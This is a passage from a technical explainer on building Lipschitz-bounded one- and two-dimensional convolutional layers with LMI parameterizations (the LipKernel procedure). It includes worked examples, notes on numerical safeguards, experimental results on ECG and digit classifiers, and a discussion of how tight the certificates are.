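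For 64 input channels, 64 output channels and three taps, Z has 12,288 entries, as many as the kernel. Y adds 4,096, H adds 16,384 and Γ adds 64. The optimizer therefore adjusts nearly three times as many parameters as the kernel has weights, although only the kernel is needed after training. These counts do not depend on the length of the signal, whereas layers that apply the Cayley transform one frequency at a time need more matrix inverses for a longer signal.

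### A linear two-tap layer

Pauli and colleagues also give a version for a single linear convolution with Lipschitz bound ρ, setting X_in = ρ²I and X_out = Λ = I. The kernel is Ĉ = ŨᵀL_F, where Ũ stacks the two outputs of the Cayley transform and therefore satisfies ŨᵀŨ = I. The bound holds because ĈF⁻¹Ĉᵀ = ŨᵀŨ = I, which equals 2Λ − X_out.

With one channel, two taps and ρ = 1, all the formulas reduce to numbers:

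P = 1/(1 + h² + ε), K[1] = cos θ·√P, K[0] = sin θ·√(1 − P).

The optimizer changes h, which sets P, and z = tan(θ/2), which sets the angle θ. As shown earlier, such a filter has Lipschitz constant |K[0]| + |K[1]| over signals of every length.

| P | θ | K[0] | K[1] | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45° | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 90° | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 45° | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
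| 0.9 | 18.4° | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

All four filters satisfy the LMI for ρ = 1, but only two attain the bound. In the second row, P reserves half of the bound for the stored input, but K[1] = 0, so Δx²/2 goes unused at each position. The optimizer can recover this slack by increasing h, which lowers P and allows a larger K[0], but the construction doesn't require this. A layer certified for ρ = 1 can therefore have a true Lipschitz constant well below 1.

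One can also ask which two-tap kernels the formulas reach. Since cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, the taps must satisfy

K[1]²/P + K[0]²/(1 − P) = 1.

The left side is smallest at P = |K[1]|/(|K[0]| + |K[1]|), where it equals (|K[0]| + |K[1]|)². If both taps are nonzero, it grows without limit as P approaches 0 or 1. So, leaving ε aside, every such kernel with |K[0]| + |K[1]| ≤ 1 has a suitable P, and it has two if the sum is less than 1. For example, P = 0.2 and P = 0.8 both give the kernel (0.4, 0.4), which has Lipschitz constant 0.8.

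The formulas cannot produce a few kernels on the edges, though they come close. The kernel with K[0] = 1 and K[1] = 0 would need P = 0 and hence an infinite h. A filter that only delays the signal and reverses its sign, with K[0] = 0 and K[1] < 0, would need θ = 180°, which the Cayley transform cannot produce. The constant ε also keeps P slightly below 1, so with ε = 0.01 the largest pure delay has K[1] = 0.995 instead of 1.

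### Which kernels the procedure reaches

With more taps, the off-diagonal entries of H become important. If P is diagonal, the same calculation as for two taps shows that the sum of the taps' absolute values cannot exceed ρ. For ρ = 1, this still allows the three-tap moving average, which has taps of 1/3 and a Lipschitz constant of 1. But it limits k to 1/3 for the kernel k·(1, 1, −1), even though the peak of that kernel's frequency response is only √5·k. With a full matrix P, the LMI is exact for a linear convolution along one axis, so k can approach 1/√5 ≈ 0.447.

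Wang and Manchester proved that their parameterization is complete for fully connected layers. For one-dimensional convolutions with an activation, nearly the same result follows from running the steps backwards. If a kernel satisfies the layer LMI for some P, Λ, X_in and X_out, with F positive definite, then reversing the two Schur complements shows that T − ATAᵀ − BX_in⁻¹Bᵀ is positive definite. If the smallest eigenvalue of this matrix is at least ε, subtracting εI leaves a matrix that factors as HᵀH, which gives H.

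The kernel formula then determines V, and the LMI ensures that I − VᵀV has no negative eigenvalues. Let U be the symmetric square root of this matrix, which also has no negative eigenvalues. U therefore avoids the eigenvalue −1, which the Cayley transform excludes, so the transform can produce U and V. The resulting gain matrix may be larger than the original X_out, but it becomes the next layer's X_in, and a larger X_in only makes that layer's LMI easier to satisfy. Among kernels that satisfy the LMI, the procedure therefore misses only those for which every certificate falls short of the margin ε. It also misses networks that have Lipschitz bound ρ but fail the LMI.

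### Maximum pooling

Maximum pooling requires a diagonal gain matrix, and 2ΓUᵀUΓ is generally not diagonal. Pauli and colleagues therefore choose X_out first, as a diagonal matrix of free variables squared. With another free diagonal matrix Γ̃, they set

Λ = ½(Γ̃² + X_out) and Ĉ = Λ⁻¹Γ̃ŨᵀL_F.

Now ΛĈF⁻¹ĈᵀΛ = Γ̃ŨᵀŨΓ̃ = Γ̃² = 2Λ − X_out, so the Schur complement is again zero. (This is for windows that do not overlap. Otherwise μ²X_out replaces X_out in Λ, where μ is the Lipschitz constant of the pooling.)

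This version excludes more kernels than the LMI does. Ũ has (r + 1)c_in rows and c_out orthonormal columns, so c_out cannot exceed (r + 1)c_in. For example, a first layer with one input channel and three taps could have at most three output channels. (*LipKernel* lists only r·c_in rows for the free matrix behind Ũ, which is one tap too few to match L_F.) Because the columns are perpendicular, no two output channels can have the same nonzero kernel, however small its weights. The version for linear layers has the same limits. Replacing Ũ with the V of a Cayley transform would remove them, because VᵀV ⪯ I is enough for the proof.

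### Numerical safeguards

The formulas divide by Γ and invert X_in, so they do not work for every parameter value. If an entry of Γ is zero, the kernel is undefined. If U is singular, then so is X_out, and the next layer cannot invert it. In the scalar case this happens at z = ±1, where the layer leaves none of the budget for later layers. Pauli and colleagues assume that Γ and L are nonsingular and report that this was always true in their experiments.

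Writing Γ = diag(e^γ), as Wang and Manchester do, guarantees that the diagonal entries are positive for every γ. In *LipKernel*, Pauli and colleagues suggest a similar form for L, with a diagonal matrix of exponentials between two orthogonal matrices.

The constant ε keeps F from being singular, so the Cholesky decomposition exists. It must be much smaller than the entries of X_in⁻¹, which equal 1/ρ² in the first layer. For ρ = 50 these entries are 0.0004, and ε = 0.01 would be 25 times as large. In the linear two-tap layer, P could then be no larger than about 96, which would limit K[1] to 9.8 although the bound allows values up to 50.

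### Classifying heartbeats

Pauli and colleagues tested the procedure on electrocardiograms from the MIT-BIH arrhythmia database, a common benchmark for one-dimensional networks. The samples fall into five classes: normal beats, left bundle branch block, right bundle branch block, premature atrial contractions, and premature ventricular contractions. They trained small convolutional networks on 13,245 samples, using an ordinary notebook computer, and tested them on another 13,245.

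They compared networks with a built-in bound of 5, 10 or 50 with unconstrained networks and with L2-regularized ones. L2 regularization is a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, times a chosen factor. After training, they computed a certified upper bound for every network with the SDP for one-dimensional networks that Pauli and colleagues had introduced earlier, and an empirical lower bound. The following values are averages over five networks of each kind:

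| Network | Test accuracy | Certified upper bound | Empirical lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 94.9% | 147 | 28.3 |
| L2-regularized, factor 0.05 | 92.4% | 45.7 | 13.2 |
| L2-regularized, factor 0.1 | 90.6% | 33.9 | 10.2 |
| Bounded, ρ = 50 | 94.7% | 45.3 | 15.1 |
| Bounded, ρ = 10 | 90.0% | 9.85 | 4.06 |
| Bounded, ρ = 5 | 84.8% | 4.99 | 2.20 |

At ρ = 50, the certified bound is less than a third of the unconstrained network's, and accuracy is 0.2 points lower, or about 26 test samples. Without figures for the spread among the five networks, that accuracy difference may be due to chance. Tighter bounds clearly reduce accuracy. At ρ = 5, the network misclassifies 15.2 per cent of the samples, about three times as many as the unconstrained network.

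The built-in bound compares favourably with L2 regularization. The network regularized with factor 0.05 has almost the same certified bound as the one with ρ = 50, but its accuracy is 2.3 points lower. With factor 0.1, the regularized network is about as accurate as the one with ρ = 10, but its certified bound is more than three times as large. Training failed under stronger regularization, while the bounded networks still trained at very low ρ. The empirical lower bounds suggest that the advantage comes partly from smaller Lipschitz constants and partly from a tighter certificate. At ρ = 50 the lower bound is 15.1, compared with 13.2 for the regularized network with almost the same certified bound.

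The experiment uses one dataset and one small architecture. It shows that the procedure can train useful networks and that it beats a general-purpose penalty on this task. It does not show whether the LMI improves on other ways to bound the Lipschitz constant, because it includes no networks with spectral normalization or orthogonal layers.

Pauli and colleagues also attacked some of the networks with projected gradient descent, which changes the input step by step to increase the loss while staying within a given distance of the original. As the permitted distance grew, the bounded networks with ρ = 10 and ρ = 50 kept higher accuracy than the unconstrained and regularized ones. A stronger attack might lower all these accuracies, and the paper reports no certified robust accuracy. The networks were trained with ordinary cross-entropy, which does not set a target for the gap between the top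 two scores. Brau and colleagues warn that a Lipschitz-bounded network trained without regard to that gap can produce certificates that are correct but close to zero.

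## Building 2-D layers: the LipKernel procedure

The one-dimensional procedure chooses the storage matrix P before computing the kernel. In the Roesser realization of an image layer, A₁₂ and B₁ contain every kernel row below the first, so P has to suit weights that are themselves changing. P must also consist of two separate blocks, P₁ and P₂. In *LipKernel*, Pauli and colleagues handle both complications by treating the lower kernel rows as free variables, computing P₂ and P₁ from them, and then computing the first row.

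### Finding P one axis at a time

Write T for P⁻¹, as in the one-dimensional case. The same two Schur complements show that the block F of the layer LMI is positive definite exactly when

T − ATAᵀ − BX_in⁻¹Bᵀ

is positive definite. In one dimension, the procedure sets this expression equal to HᵀH + εI and solves for T by a finite sum. With two axes, T must be block diagonal, with blocks T₁ and T₂, and Pauli and colleagues note that the equation then has no solution in general. The 2×2 kernel with all taps 1/4 shows why. With one channel and X_in = 1, the off-diagonal entry of the expression is −1/4 for every choice of T₁ and T₂. A right-hand side built from an arbitrary H would almost never have that entry.

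The way out is to prescribe less. The off-diagonal block may take whatever value it likes, as long as the whole matrix is positive definite. Let E = BX_in⁻¹Bᵀ, with blocks E₁₁, E₁₂ and E₂₂. Since A₂₁ = 0, the expression has the blocks

[ T₁ − A₁₁T₁A₁₁ᵀ − A₁₂T₂A₁₂ᵀ − E₁₁, −N ; −Nᵀ, R₂ ],

where N = E₁₂ + A₁₂T₂A₂₂ᵀ and R₂ = T₂ − A₂₂T₂A₂₂ᵀ − E₂₂.

R₂ contains neither T₁ nor any kernel weight, because the stored pixels do not depend on the partial sums. T₂ is therefore an ordinary one-dimensional problem along the image rows. With a free square matrix H₂,

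S₂ = E₂₂ + H₂ᵀH₂ + εI, T₂ = S₂ + A₂₂S₂A₂₂ᵀ + A₂₂²S₂(A₂₂ᵀ)² + …,

and this makes R₂ = H₂ᵀH₂ + εI, which is positive definite. By the Schur complement, the whole matrix is positive definite if T₁ − A₁₁T₁A₁₁ᵀ − E₁ is, where

E₁ = E₁₁ + A₁₂T₂A₁₂ᵀ + NR₂⁻¹Nᵀ.

Everything in E₁ is known by now, so finding T₁ is a second one-dimensional problem, this time down the columns:

S₁ = E₁ + H₁ᵀH₁ + εI, T₁ = S₁ + A₁₁S₁A₁₁ᵀ + A₁₁²S₁(A₁₁ᵀ)² + ….

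Because A₁₁ and A₂₂ only shift entries, the sum for T₁ has r₁ nonzero terms and the sum for T₂ has r₂. For a 3×3 layer with 64 input and 64 output channels, the paper's formulas include 65 terms, but only the first two are nonzero.

E₁ measures how strongly inputs can drive the partial sums. For one channel and a 2×2 kernel with lower row (a, b) and X_in = 1, it equals

E₁ = a²(1 + h) + b²(1 + 1/h),

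where h stands for H₂² + ε. The smallest value over h is (|a| + |b|)², the squared Lipschitz constant of the lower row on its own, and it occurs at h = |b|/|a|. For the averaging kernel this gives h = 1, T₂ = 2 and E₁ = 1/4.

### The fixed part of the output matrix

In one dimension, the kernel formula can set all of C and D. In the 2-D Roesser realization, C₁ is a fixed matrix of zeros and ones that reads out the finished partial sums, so the formula can set only C₂ and D, which hold the first row of the kernel.

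To see what this changes, split F into F₁, which belongs to the partial sums x₁, F₂, which belongs to the stored pixels and the current input, and F₁₂, which links them. The layer LMI becomes

[ F₁, F₁₂, −C₁ᵀΛ ; F₁₂ᵀ, F₂, −Ĉ₂ᵀΛ ; −ΛC₁, −ΛĈ₂, 2Λ − X_out ] ⪰ 0, with Ĉ₂ = [ C₂, D ].

Eliminating F₁ with the Schur complement turns the bottom right block into 2Λ − X_out − ΛΨΛ, where Ψ = C₁F₁⁻¹C₁ᵀ. No choice of Ĉ₂ can help if this block has a negative eigenvalue. With one channel the condition reads 2λ − λ²Ψ ≥ X_out, so λ must be smaller than 2/Ψ. In general the multiplier Λ must be small enough, or equivalently its inverse Γ = Λ⁻¹ must be large enough for 2Γ − Ψ to be positive definite. (In the one-dimensional procedure Γ was the square root of Λ. Here it is the inverse.)

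Γ has to be diagonal, and Ψ generally is not. Pauli and colleagues therefore use diagonal dominance, a condition under which each diagonal entry of a matrix exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. A symmetric matrix with this property is positive definite. Their formula for the entries of Γ is

γᵢ = ε + δᵢ² + ½ · (the sum over j of |Ψᵢⱼ| · qⱼ/qᵢ),

where the δᵢ are free and the qᵢ are positive numbers that the optimizer can also change. If all the qᵢ are equal, γᵢ exceeds half the absolute row sum of Ψ, which makes 2Γ − Ψ diagonally dominant. Other values of q rescale the matrix before the test. Rescaling leaves the eigenvalues as they are but lets one channel have a smaller γ in exchange for a larger one elsewhere. The scaled test comes from *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* by Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023).

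An alternative in the same paper replaces the row sum with the largest eigenvalue of Ψ:

γᵢ = ε + δᵢ² + ½ · λ_max(Ψ).

Both formulas guarantee a valid Γ, but neither produces every valid one. If Ψ = diag(1, 4), positive definiteness requires γ₁ > 1/2 and γ₂ > 2, and diagonal dominance allows all of these values. The eigenvalue formula requires both γ₁ and γ₂ to be at least 2. This limits X_out for the first channel to at most (2·2 − 1)/2² = 0.75, compared with 1 at γ₁ = 1, and raises that channel's certified gain by about 15 per cent.

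With three or more channels, the eigenvalue formula can be the better one. For

Ψ = [ 1, 0.4, 0.4 ; 0.4, 1, −0.4 ; 0.4, −0.4, 1 ],

the largest eigenvalue is 1.4, so γ = 0.7 suffices for all three channels. Diagonal dominance forces at least one γ above 0.9 for every choice of q, because it ignores the signs of the entries. With two channels the signs do not matter, and the scaled test reaches every valid Γ apart from the margin ε.

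Combining the two ideas removes the restriction. For any positive diagonal matrix E_d, Γ = tE_d is valid when t is larger than half the largest eigenvalue of E_d^(−1/2)ΨE_d^(−1/2), and every valid Γ has this form. The paper does not include this version, which takes no more computation than the eigenvalue formula.

### From free variables to a kernel

The procedure for a convolution followed by an activation is then:

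1. Take X_in = L_inᵀL_in from the previous layer, or ρ²I at the start.
2. Fill A₁₂ and B₁ with free variables. These are the kernel rows K[1, ·] to K[r₁, ·].
3. Compute T₂ from X_in and H₂.
4. Compute E₁ and then T₁ from H₁. Invert both T matrices to get P₁ and P₂.
5. Form F and split it into F₁, F₁₂ and F₂.
6. Compute Ψ, then Γ from δ and q, and factor 2Γ − Ψ = L_ΓᵀL_Γ by a Cholesky decomposition.
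7. Factor F₂ − F₁₂ᵀF₁⁻¹F₁₂ = L_FᵀL_F in the same way.
8. Apply the Cayley transform to Y and Z to get U and V.
9. Compute the first kernel row as Ĉ₂ = C₁F₁⁻¹F₁₂ − L_ΓᵀVᵀL_F.
10. Pass on L = UL_ΓΓ⁻¹, so that X_out = LᵀL.

The proof again ends in an exact cancellation. After eliminating F₁ and multiplying by Γ on both sides, the LMI requires

2Γ − Ψ − ΓX_outΓ − (C₁F₁⁻¹F₁₂ − Ĉ₂)(L_FᵀL_F)⁻¹(C₁F₁⁻¹F₁₂ − Ĉ₂)ᵀ ⪰ 0.

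Step 9 makes the last product equal to L_ΓᵀVᵀVL_Γ, and step 10 makes ΓX_outΓ equal to L_ΓᵀUᵀUL_Γ. Since UᵀU + VᵀV = I, their sum is L_ΓᵀL_Γ = 2Γ − Ψ, so the left side is zero.

The averaging kernel followed by ReLU makes a convenient test case for an implementation. Let ρ = 1, H₂² + ε = 1, H₁² + ε = 1/4, δ² + ε = 3/4 and Z = (−0.184, −0.260)ᵀ. The steps give:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
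| Lower row (K[1,1], K[1,0]) | free | (0.25, 0.25) |
| T₂ | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| T₁ | 1/4 + 1/4 | 1/2 |
| P₁ and P₂ | 1/T₁ and 1/T₂ | 2 and 1/2 |
| F₁ and F₁₂ | P₁ and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| F₂ | from P₁, P₂ and the lower row | [ 3/8, −1/8 ; −1/8, 3/8 ] |
| Ψ | 1/F₁ | 1/2 |
| Γ | 3/4 + Ψ/2 | 1 |
| L_Γ | √(2 − 1/2) | 1.225 |
| L_F | Cholesky factor of F₂ | [ 0.612, −0.204 ; 0, 0.577 ] |
| U and V | Cayley transform | 0.816 and (−0.333, −0.471)ᵀ |
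| First row (K[0,1], K[0,0]) | −L_ΓVᵀL_F | (0.25, 0.25) |
| X_out | (U·L_Γ/Γ)² | 1 |

P₁, P₂ and ρ match the certificate found by hand for this kernel, and adding the activation has not loosened the bound.

An implementer needs to correct a few details in the theorems. L_F has c_in(r₂ + 1) rows, one block of c_in for each tap in a kernel row, so V and Z need that many rows too. The theorem for layers without maximum pooling lists only c_in. The theorem for maximum pooling gives B₁ one column per output channel, but it needs one per input channel. The paper also allows the entries of q to be any real numbers, but the proof needs them to be positive. If Ψ = [ 1, 0.9 ; 0.9, 1 ] and q = (1, −1), the formula gives γ close to 0.05 and 2Γ − Ψ has a negative eigenvalue. Writing each qᵢ as an exponential avoids this. The dimension errors appear in both the first version, which Pauli and colleagues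 published in October 2024, and the revised version, which dates from 2025 or later.

With the corrected sizes, a 3×3 layer with 64 channels on each side has 73,856 free variables apart from the bias, about twice as many as the kernel has weights. Of these variables, 24,576 are kernel weights, the six taps of the lower two rows. Automatic differentiation computes the gradient through the inverses and Cholesky factors. After training, the user computes the kernel once, stores it and discards everything else. The network then runs as an ordinary convolutional network. In the paper's timings, this was two to three orders of magnitude faster than using layers built in the Fourier domain.

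### What the free rows cost

Six of the nine taps can take any value, and the layer still has a guaranteed bound because the procedure accounts for these taps in X_out. As the lower rows grow, X_out becomes smaller, which constrains the following layers more tightly.

With one channel, ρ = 1, the lower row (10, 10) and the same H₁ and H₂ as before, E₁ = 400 and Ψ = 400.25. The maximum of (2γ − Ψ)/γ² is 1/Ψ, at γ = Ψ, so X_out is at most about 0.0025. The layer may amplify a difference between inputs twentyfold, but if the final linear layer has a single weight, that weight must be below 0.05, which keeps the Lipschitz bound of the whole network at 1.

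A poor choice of the free variables can use up this allowance needlessly. In the averaging kernel, the lower row has a Lipschitz constant of only 1/2. If H₂ shrinks until H₂² + ε = 0.0001, then E₁ rises from 0.25 to about 625, and X_out falls below 0.0016. The bound remains valid, but it allows for a 25-fold amplification of differences that the layer cannot produce. A sharp drop in X_out from one layer to the next without correspondingly large weights is a sign of this problem. The optimizer can correct it by enlarging H₂, which the construction allows.

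### Which kernels the procedure reaches

Running the steps backwards shows which kernels the procedure misses. Suppose a kernel satisfies the layer LMI with some P₁, P₂, Λ, X_in and X_out, and F is positive definite. Then R₂ and T₁ − A₁₁T₁A₁₁ᵀ − E₁ are positive definite. If their eigenvalues are all at least ε, they determine H₂ and H₁, and the kernel's first row then determines V and U as in one dimension. The only other requirement is that Γ = Λ⁻¹ satisfies the formula for γ. Apart from the margin ε, the procedure therefore misses only kernels for which no certificate has a Γ that satisfies this formula.

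The margin usually restricts the kernel only slightly. For the earlier kernel k·[ 1, 1 ; 1, −1 ], the LMI with ρ = 1 allows k up to 0.3536, but F is singular at exactly this value, so the procedure cannot reach it. With a margin ε in T₁, the condition becomes 8k² ≤ 1 − ε. For ε = 0.01, k can still be as large as 0.3518, which is half a per cent lower.

As in one dimension, kernels that fail the LMI are out of reach even if their true Lipschitz constant is small enough.

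### Layers with pooling

Average pooling with Lipschitz constant μ changes only the matrix that the layer passes on, which becomes L = UL_ΓΓ⁻¹/μ. For 2×2 windows without overlap, μ = 1/2, so X_out becomes four times as large and the next layer gains a factor of two.

Maximum pooling again requires a diagonal X_out, which LᵀL generally is not. Pauli and colleagues first compute

ηᵢ = ε + δᵢ² + (the sum over j of |Ψᵢⱼ| · qⱼ/qᵢ)

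and then, with another free number ωᵢ per channel, set γᵢ = ηᵢ/2 + ωᵢ² and give X_out the diagonal entries 2ωᵢ²/(γᵢμ)². The choice is such that 2Γ − μ²ΓX_outΓ − Ψ reduces to a matrix with the ηᵢ on the diagonal minus Ψ, which is diagonally dominant. Its Cholesky factor is the new L_Γ. The first kernel row is C₁F₁⁻¹F₁₂ − L_ΓᵀŨᵀL_F, where Ũ comes from the Cayley transform and satisfies ŨᵀŨ = I. An ωᵢ of zero would make X_out singular, so it is safer to write ωᵢ² as an exponential too.

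Ũ has c_in(r₂ + 1) rows and c_out orthonormal columns. Such a matrix exists only if

c_in(r₂ + 1) ≥ c_out.

The restriction is severe in the first layer, which has few input channels. With three colour channels and a 3×3 kernel, the layer can have at most nine output channels. One of the digit classifiers that Pauli and colleagues trained uses average pooling and begins with one input channel, a 4×4 kernel and 16 output channels. With maximum pooling instead, Ũ would need 16 orthonormal columns with only four entries each, which is impossible. A taller kernel would not help, because only the first kernel row passes through Ũ.

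The failure usually shows up immediately as a mismatch of matrix sizes. A Cayley routine that transposes wide matrices first would instead return four orthonormal rows. The bound would still hold, because ŨᵀŨ would then have no eigenvalue above 1, which is enough for the proof. A cleaner fix, as in one dimension, is to replace Ũ with the V of an ordinary Cayley transform. The published results include no network with maximum pooling, so they do not show how well either form trains.

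### Stride, dilation and the last layer

A strided layer collects patches of pixels into longer input vectors, as before. The gain matrix of a patch is block diagonal, with one copy of X_in per pixel. A₁₂ and B₁ then contain zeros in fixed places. The steps for T₁ and T₂ work for every A₁₂ and B₁, so the optimizer can keep these zeros fixed and change the other blocks of the two matrices. For a 3×3 kernel with stride 2, three taps are free, and the formula for Ĉ₂ determines the other six.

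However, the formula fills every entry of C₂ and D, so it cannot be used when some of those entries must be zero. This happens when the kernel is narrower than the stride, as in the 1×1 convolutions with stride 2 that some residual networks use in their shortcuts. The solution is to remove the skipped pixels from the patch.

For a dilated layer, it is simpler to build the kernel without dilation and spread it out afterwards than to treat the spread-out kernel as a large kernel with gaps. The large kernel would cause the same difficulty, because its first row would need zeros between its taps. A layer with dilation 2 splits the image into four interleaved images, one for each combination of even or odd rows and columns, and applies the compact kernel to each separately. The compact kernel's inequality holds on each image, and adding the four inequalities gives the inequality for the dilated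 layer with the same gain matrices. The layer LMI also keeps its 3×3 size.

When the image becomes a vector for the fully connected layers, the factor L repeats once per pixel. The final layer has no activation and must satisfy X_in − WᵀQW ⪰ 0, where Q weighs the network's outputs. With Q = L_QᵀL_Q, Pauli and colleagues use

W = L_Q⁻¹VᵀL_in,

which for Q = I is the formula from the one-dimensional networks.

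### Choosing ρ, or weights for directions

The designer sets ρ before training. In the paper's tests on handwritten digits, raising ρ from 1 to 4 increased one network's accuracy from 96.6 to 98.9 per cent. Rescaling the scores changes neither the predicted classes nor the certified radii, so any network with bound ρ is equivalent to one with bound 1. The rescaling is also compatible with the LMIs, which still hold when P, Λ and all gain matrices are multiplied by the same positive number. Apart from the effect of the fixed constant ε, a larger ρ therefore adds no new decision boundaries. It does change how the training loss responds, so ρ and the loss are best chosen together. When the top score is only slightly ahead of the others, training with cross-entropy continues to push it further ahead. A small ρ limits this lead, so more of the training goes into enlarging it for images that the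 network already classifies correctly.

Instead of a single number, the designer can specify two weight matrices, R for the input channels and Q for the outputs. The guarantee then reads

the sum of ΔyᵀQΔy ≤ the sum of ΔuᵀRΔu,

and the first layer starts from X_in = R. Suppose a camera's red channel has twice as much noise as the other two. Setting R to ρ² times a diagonal matrix with entries 1/4, 1 and 1 makes the network half as sensitive to changes in red. The certified region around an image is then an ellipsoid instead of a ball.

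Q can give some classes more weight than others. If Q is diagonal with entries Q₁, Q₂ and so on, the gap between the scores of classes i and j changes by at most √(1/Qᵢ + 1/Qⱼ) times the weighted size of the input change. When all entries are 1, this factor is the familiar √2. Raising one class's entry to 4 halves the bound on how far its score can move and lowers the factor for pairs with that class to 1.12. Pauli and colleagues point out that a known technique, scaling each row of the last weight matrix to norm 1, amounts to a choice of Q.

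The same construction can also guarantee strong monotonicity. Adding a multiple of the input to the output of a network g, which has Lipschitz bound ρ and as many outputs as inputs, gives f(u) = m·u + g(u). If ρ < m, then (u − u′)ᵀ(f(u) − f(u′)) ≥ (m − ρ)‖u − u′‖², so f is strongly monotone and maps different inputs to different outputs.

### Numerical failures

LipKernel's formulas guarantee the Lipschitz bound in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Pauli and colleagues implemented LipKernel in PyTorch, a machine-learning library that by default stores numbers in single precision, with about seven significant digits. For each layer, LipKernel inverts T₁, T₂, F₁ and R₂ and computes two Cholesky factors. If one of these matrices is ill-conditioned, meaning that its largest eigenvalue is far greater than its smallest, rounding errors can become large enough to invalidate the guarantee.

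The layer with the lower row (10, 10) shows how. Suppose H₁² + ε has shrunk to 0.000001, so that T₁ = 400.000001. Single-precision numbers near 400 are about 0.00003 apart, so the computer stores 400 and loses the margin entirely. In exact arithmetic F₂ is then singular,

F₂ = [ 1/4, −1/4 ; −1/4, 1/4 ],

although with the true T₁ its smaller eigenvalue is about 10⁻⁹. After rounding, the Cholesky decomposition can meet a zero or a negative number where it needs a positive one. The software then stops with an error or fills the kernel with invalid values.

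An error of this kind is at least visible. In a milder case, the factorization succeeds with an inaccurate factor, and the kernel violates its bound slightly without any warning. The following checks during training reveal the risk early:

- the smallest eigenvalue of F relative to the largest,
- the smallest diagonal entries of L_F and L_Γ, which appear as divisors in the gradients,
- the smallest singular value of each L, since the next layer inverts LᵀL.

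Computing the parameterization in double precision, with about sixteen digits, removes most of these failures, and the convolution itself can still run in single precision. Scaling ε with the matrix it protects also helps, for instance by setting it to a fixed fraction of the average diagonal entry of E₁. A constant ε that suits an E₁ of 0.25 has no effect on an E₁ of 400. The proof still holds with a scaled ε because it only requires a positive definite remainder. Weight decay on A₁₂ and B₁ keeps E₁ from becoming so large.

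### Re-certifying the exported kernel

A device runs the stored kernel, after any conversion to fewer digits, so a careful user certifies that kernel rather than the formulas that produced it. Some other Lipschitz-bounded layers need this check even more. *Technical Appendix of “1-Lipschitz Layers Compared”* (2024) describes a common method that approximates the nearest orthogonal matrix by iteration and stops after a fixed number of steps, often 3 in training and, for example, 15 at inference, so the constraint holds only approximately even before rounding. The Cayley transform has no such truncation error.

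For LipKernel the check needs no SDP, because training has already supplied P, Λ and the gain matrices. In double precision, one proceeds as follows for each convolutional layer:

1. Build A, B, C and D from the exported kernel.
2. Compute F from these matrices and the saved P and X_in, and confirm that it is positive definite.
3. Compute X_max = 2Λ − ΛĈF⁻¹ĈᵀΛ with Ĉ = [ C, D ]. This is the largest output gain matrix that the exported kernel permits. Confirm that it is positive definite.
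4. Find the largest eigenvalue s of X_max⁻¹X_out. If pooling follows, use μ²X_out in place of X_out.

Without rounding, X_max equals X_out and s is 1. With rounding, the layer satisfies its inequality with X_out/s. Fully connected layers follow the same steps, with X_in replacing F and W replacing Ĉ. For the last layer, s is the largest eigenvalue of X_in⁻¹WᵀQW. The certified bound of the exported network is ρ times the square root of the product of the s values of all layers. The original LMI always has zero eigenvalues by construction, and even slight rounding makes some of them negative, so testing it for negative eigenvalues would be misleading.

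Suppose a crude conversion changes all four taps of the averaging kernel from 0.25 to 0.26. The kernel's true Lipschitz constant is then 4 × 0.26 = 1.04. With the saved P₁ = 2, P₂ = 1/2 and Λ = 1, the steps give X_max = 0.911 and s = 1.098, so the certified bound is 1.048. An ordinary conversion to single precision would change only the last few digits of s. Rounding s up is still wise because the eigenvalue calculation has a small error of its own.

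Most deep-learning software does not reverse the kernel before sliding it over the image, unlike the convolution formula. This does not affect the certificate, because omitting the reversal is equivalent to rotating the image by 180 degrees before the layer and rotating the result back, and the sums in the inequality do not depend on the order of the pixels. Mixing up input and output channels during the export does invalidate the certificate, and the software will not report an error if the layer has the same number of each. Computing s usually reveals the mistake because X_max no longer matches X_out.

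If F fails the test, s is large, or nobody saved the certificate, the estimation SDP can certify the exported network from its weights alone. Solving it can also yield better gain matrices than those found in training, and so a bound lower than ρ. For the heartbeat classifiers built with ρ = 50, the bound was about a tenth lower on average, which enlarges the certified radii by about a tenth without retraining.

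A numerical search for pairs of inputs with a large ratio of output change to input change is a useful test of the finished program, including its padding and pooling. One pair whose ratio exceeds ρ by more than rounding error proves that something is wrong. In the digit classifiers that Pauli and colleagues built with LipKernel, the average value found by such a search stayed below ρ in every setting. This result is consistent with a correct implementation but cannot replace the certificate.

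## How tight the state-space bounds are

A bound from the SDP can exceed a network's true Lipschitz constant for several reasons. Pauli and colleagues discuss them for their estimation method, and they apply equally to LipKernel, which rests on the same LMIs:

- With two image axes, the LMI for a convolution can be loose even without an activation.
- The certificate covers images of every size, although most networks process only one.
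- The slope constraint allows activation slopes that never occur together in the network.
- At the boundary between two layers, the SDP measures differences with a quadratic expression that has to be the same at every pixel.

These losses of tightness make the certified radius of a trained network smaller than it could be. When a network is built to satisfy a given Lipschitz bound ρ, they also exclude weights that would have satisfied that bound.

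### One axis: an exact inequality

For a linear convolution along one axis, the LMI gives a tight Lipschitz bound. This follows from the bounded real lemma of control theory, also known as the Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov lemma. *Standard versus Bounded Real Lemma with infinite-dimensional state space II* (2018) gives two versions. The first assumes a minimal realization, and a positive definite P that satisfies the LMI then exists exactly when ρ is at least the peak of the frequency response. The second uses strict inequalities and assumes only stability, meaning that the state decays to zero once the input stops. A convolution is always stable because its state reaches zero within r steps, so the second version also covers layers with more input than output channels, whose usual realization is not minimal. Any ρ above the true Lipschitz constant therefore has a suitable P, and the SDP finds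 that constant up to numerical accuracy.

P comes from how much a given state can still add to the output. This amount is the largest possible value, over all later inputs, of the summed squares of the later outputs minus ρ² times the summed squares of the later inputs. If ρ is at least the true constant, the amount is finite, because otherwise an input that first produced this state and then made the difference large enough would violate the bound. The amount is a quadratic function of the state and satisfies the one-step inequality, so it can serve as the storage.

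In an image, the states along a whole row, rather than a single state, carry information from the upper part to the lower part. Their possible effect depends on all of them together. The LMI replaces this joint effect with a sum of separate terms, one for each pixel and axis, which is sufficient for a valid bound but generally not necessary.

### Two axes: how much the LMI can lose

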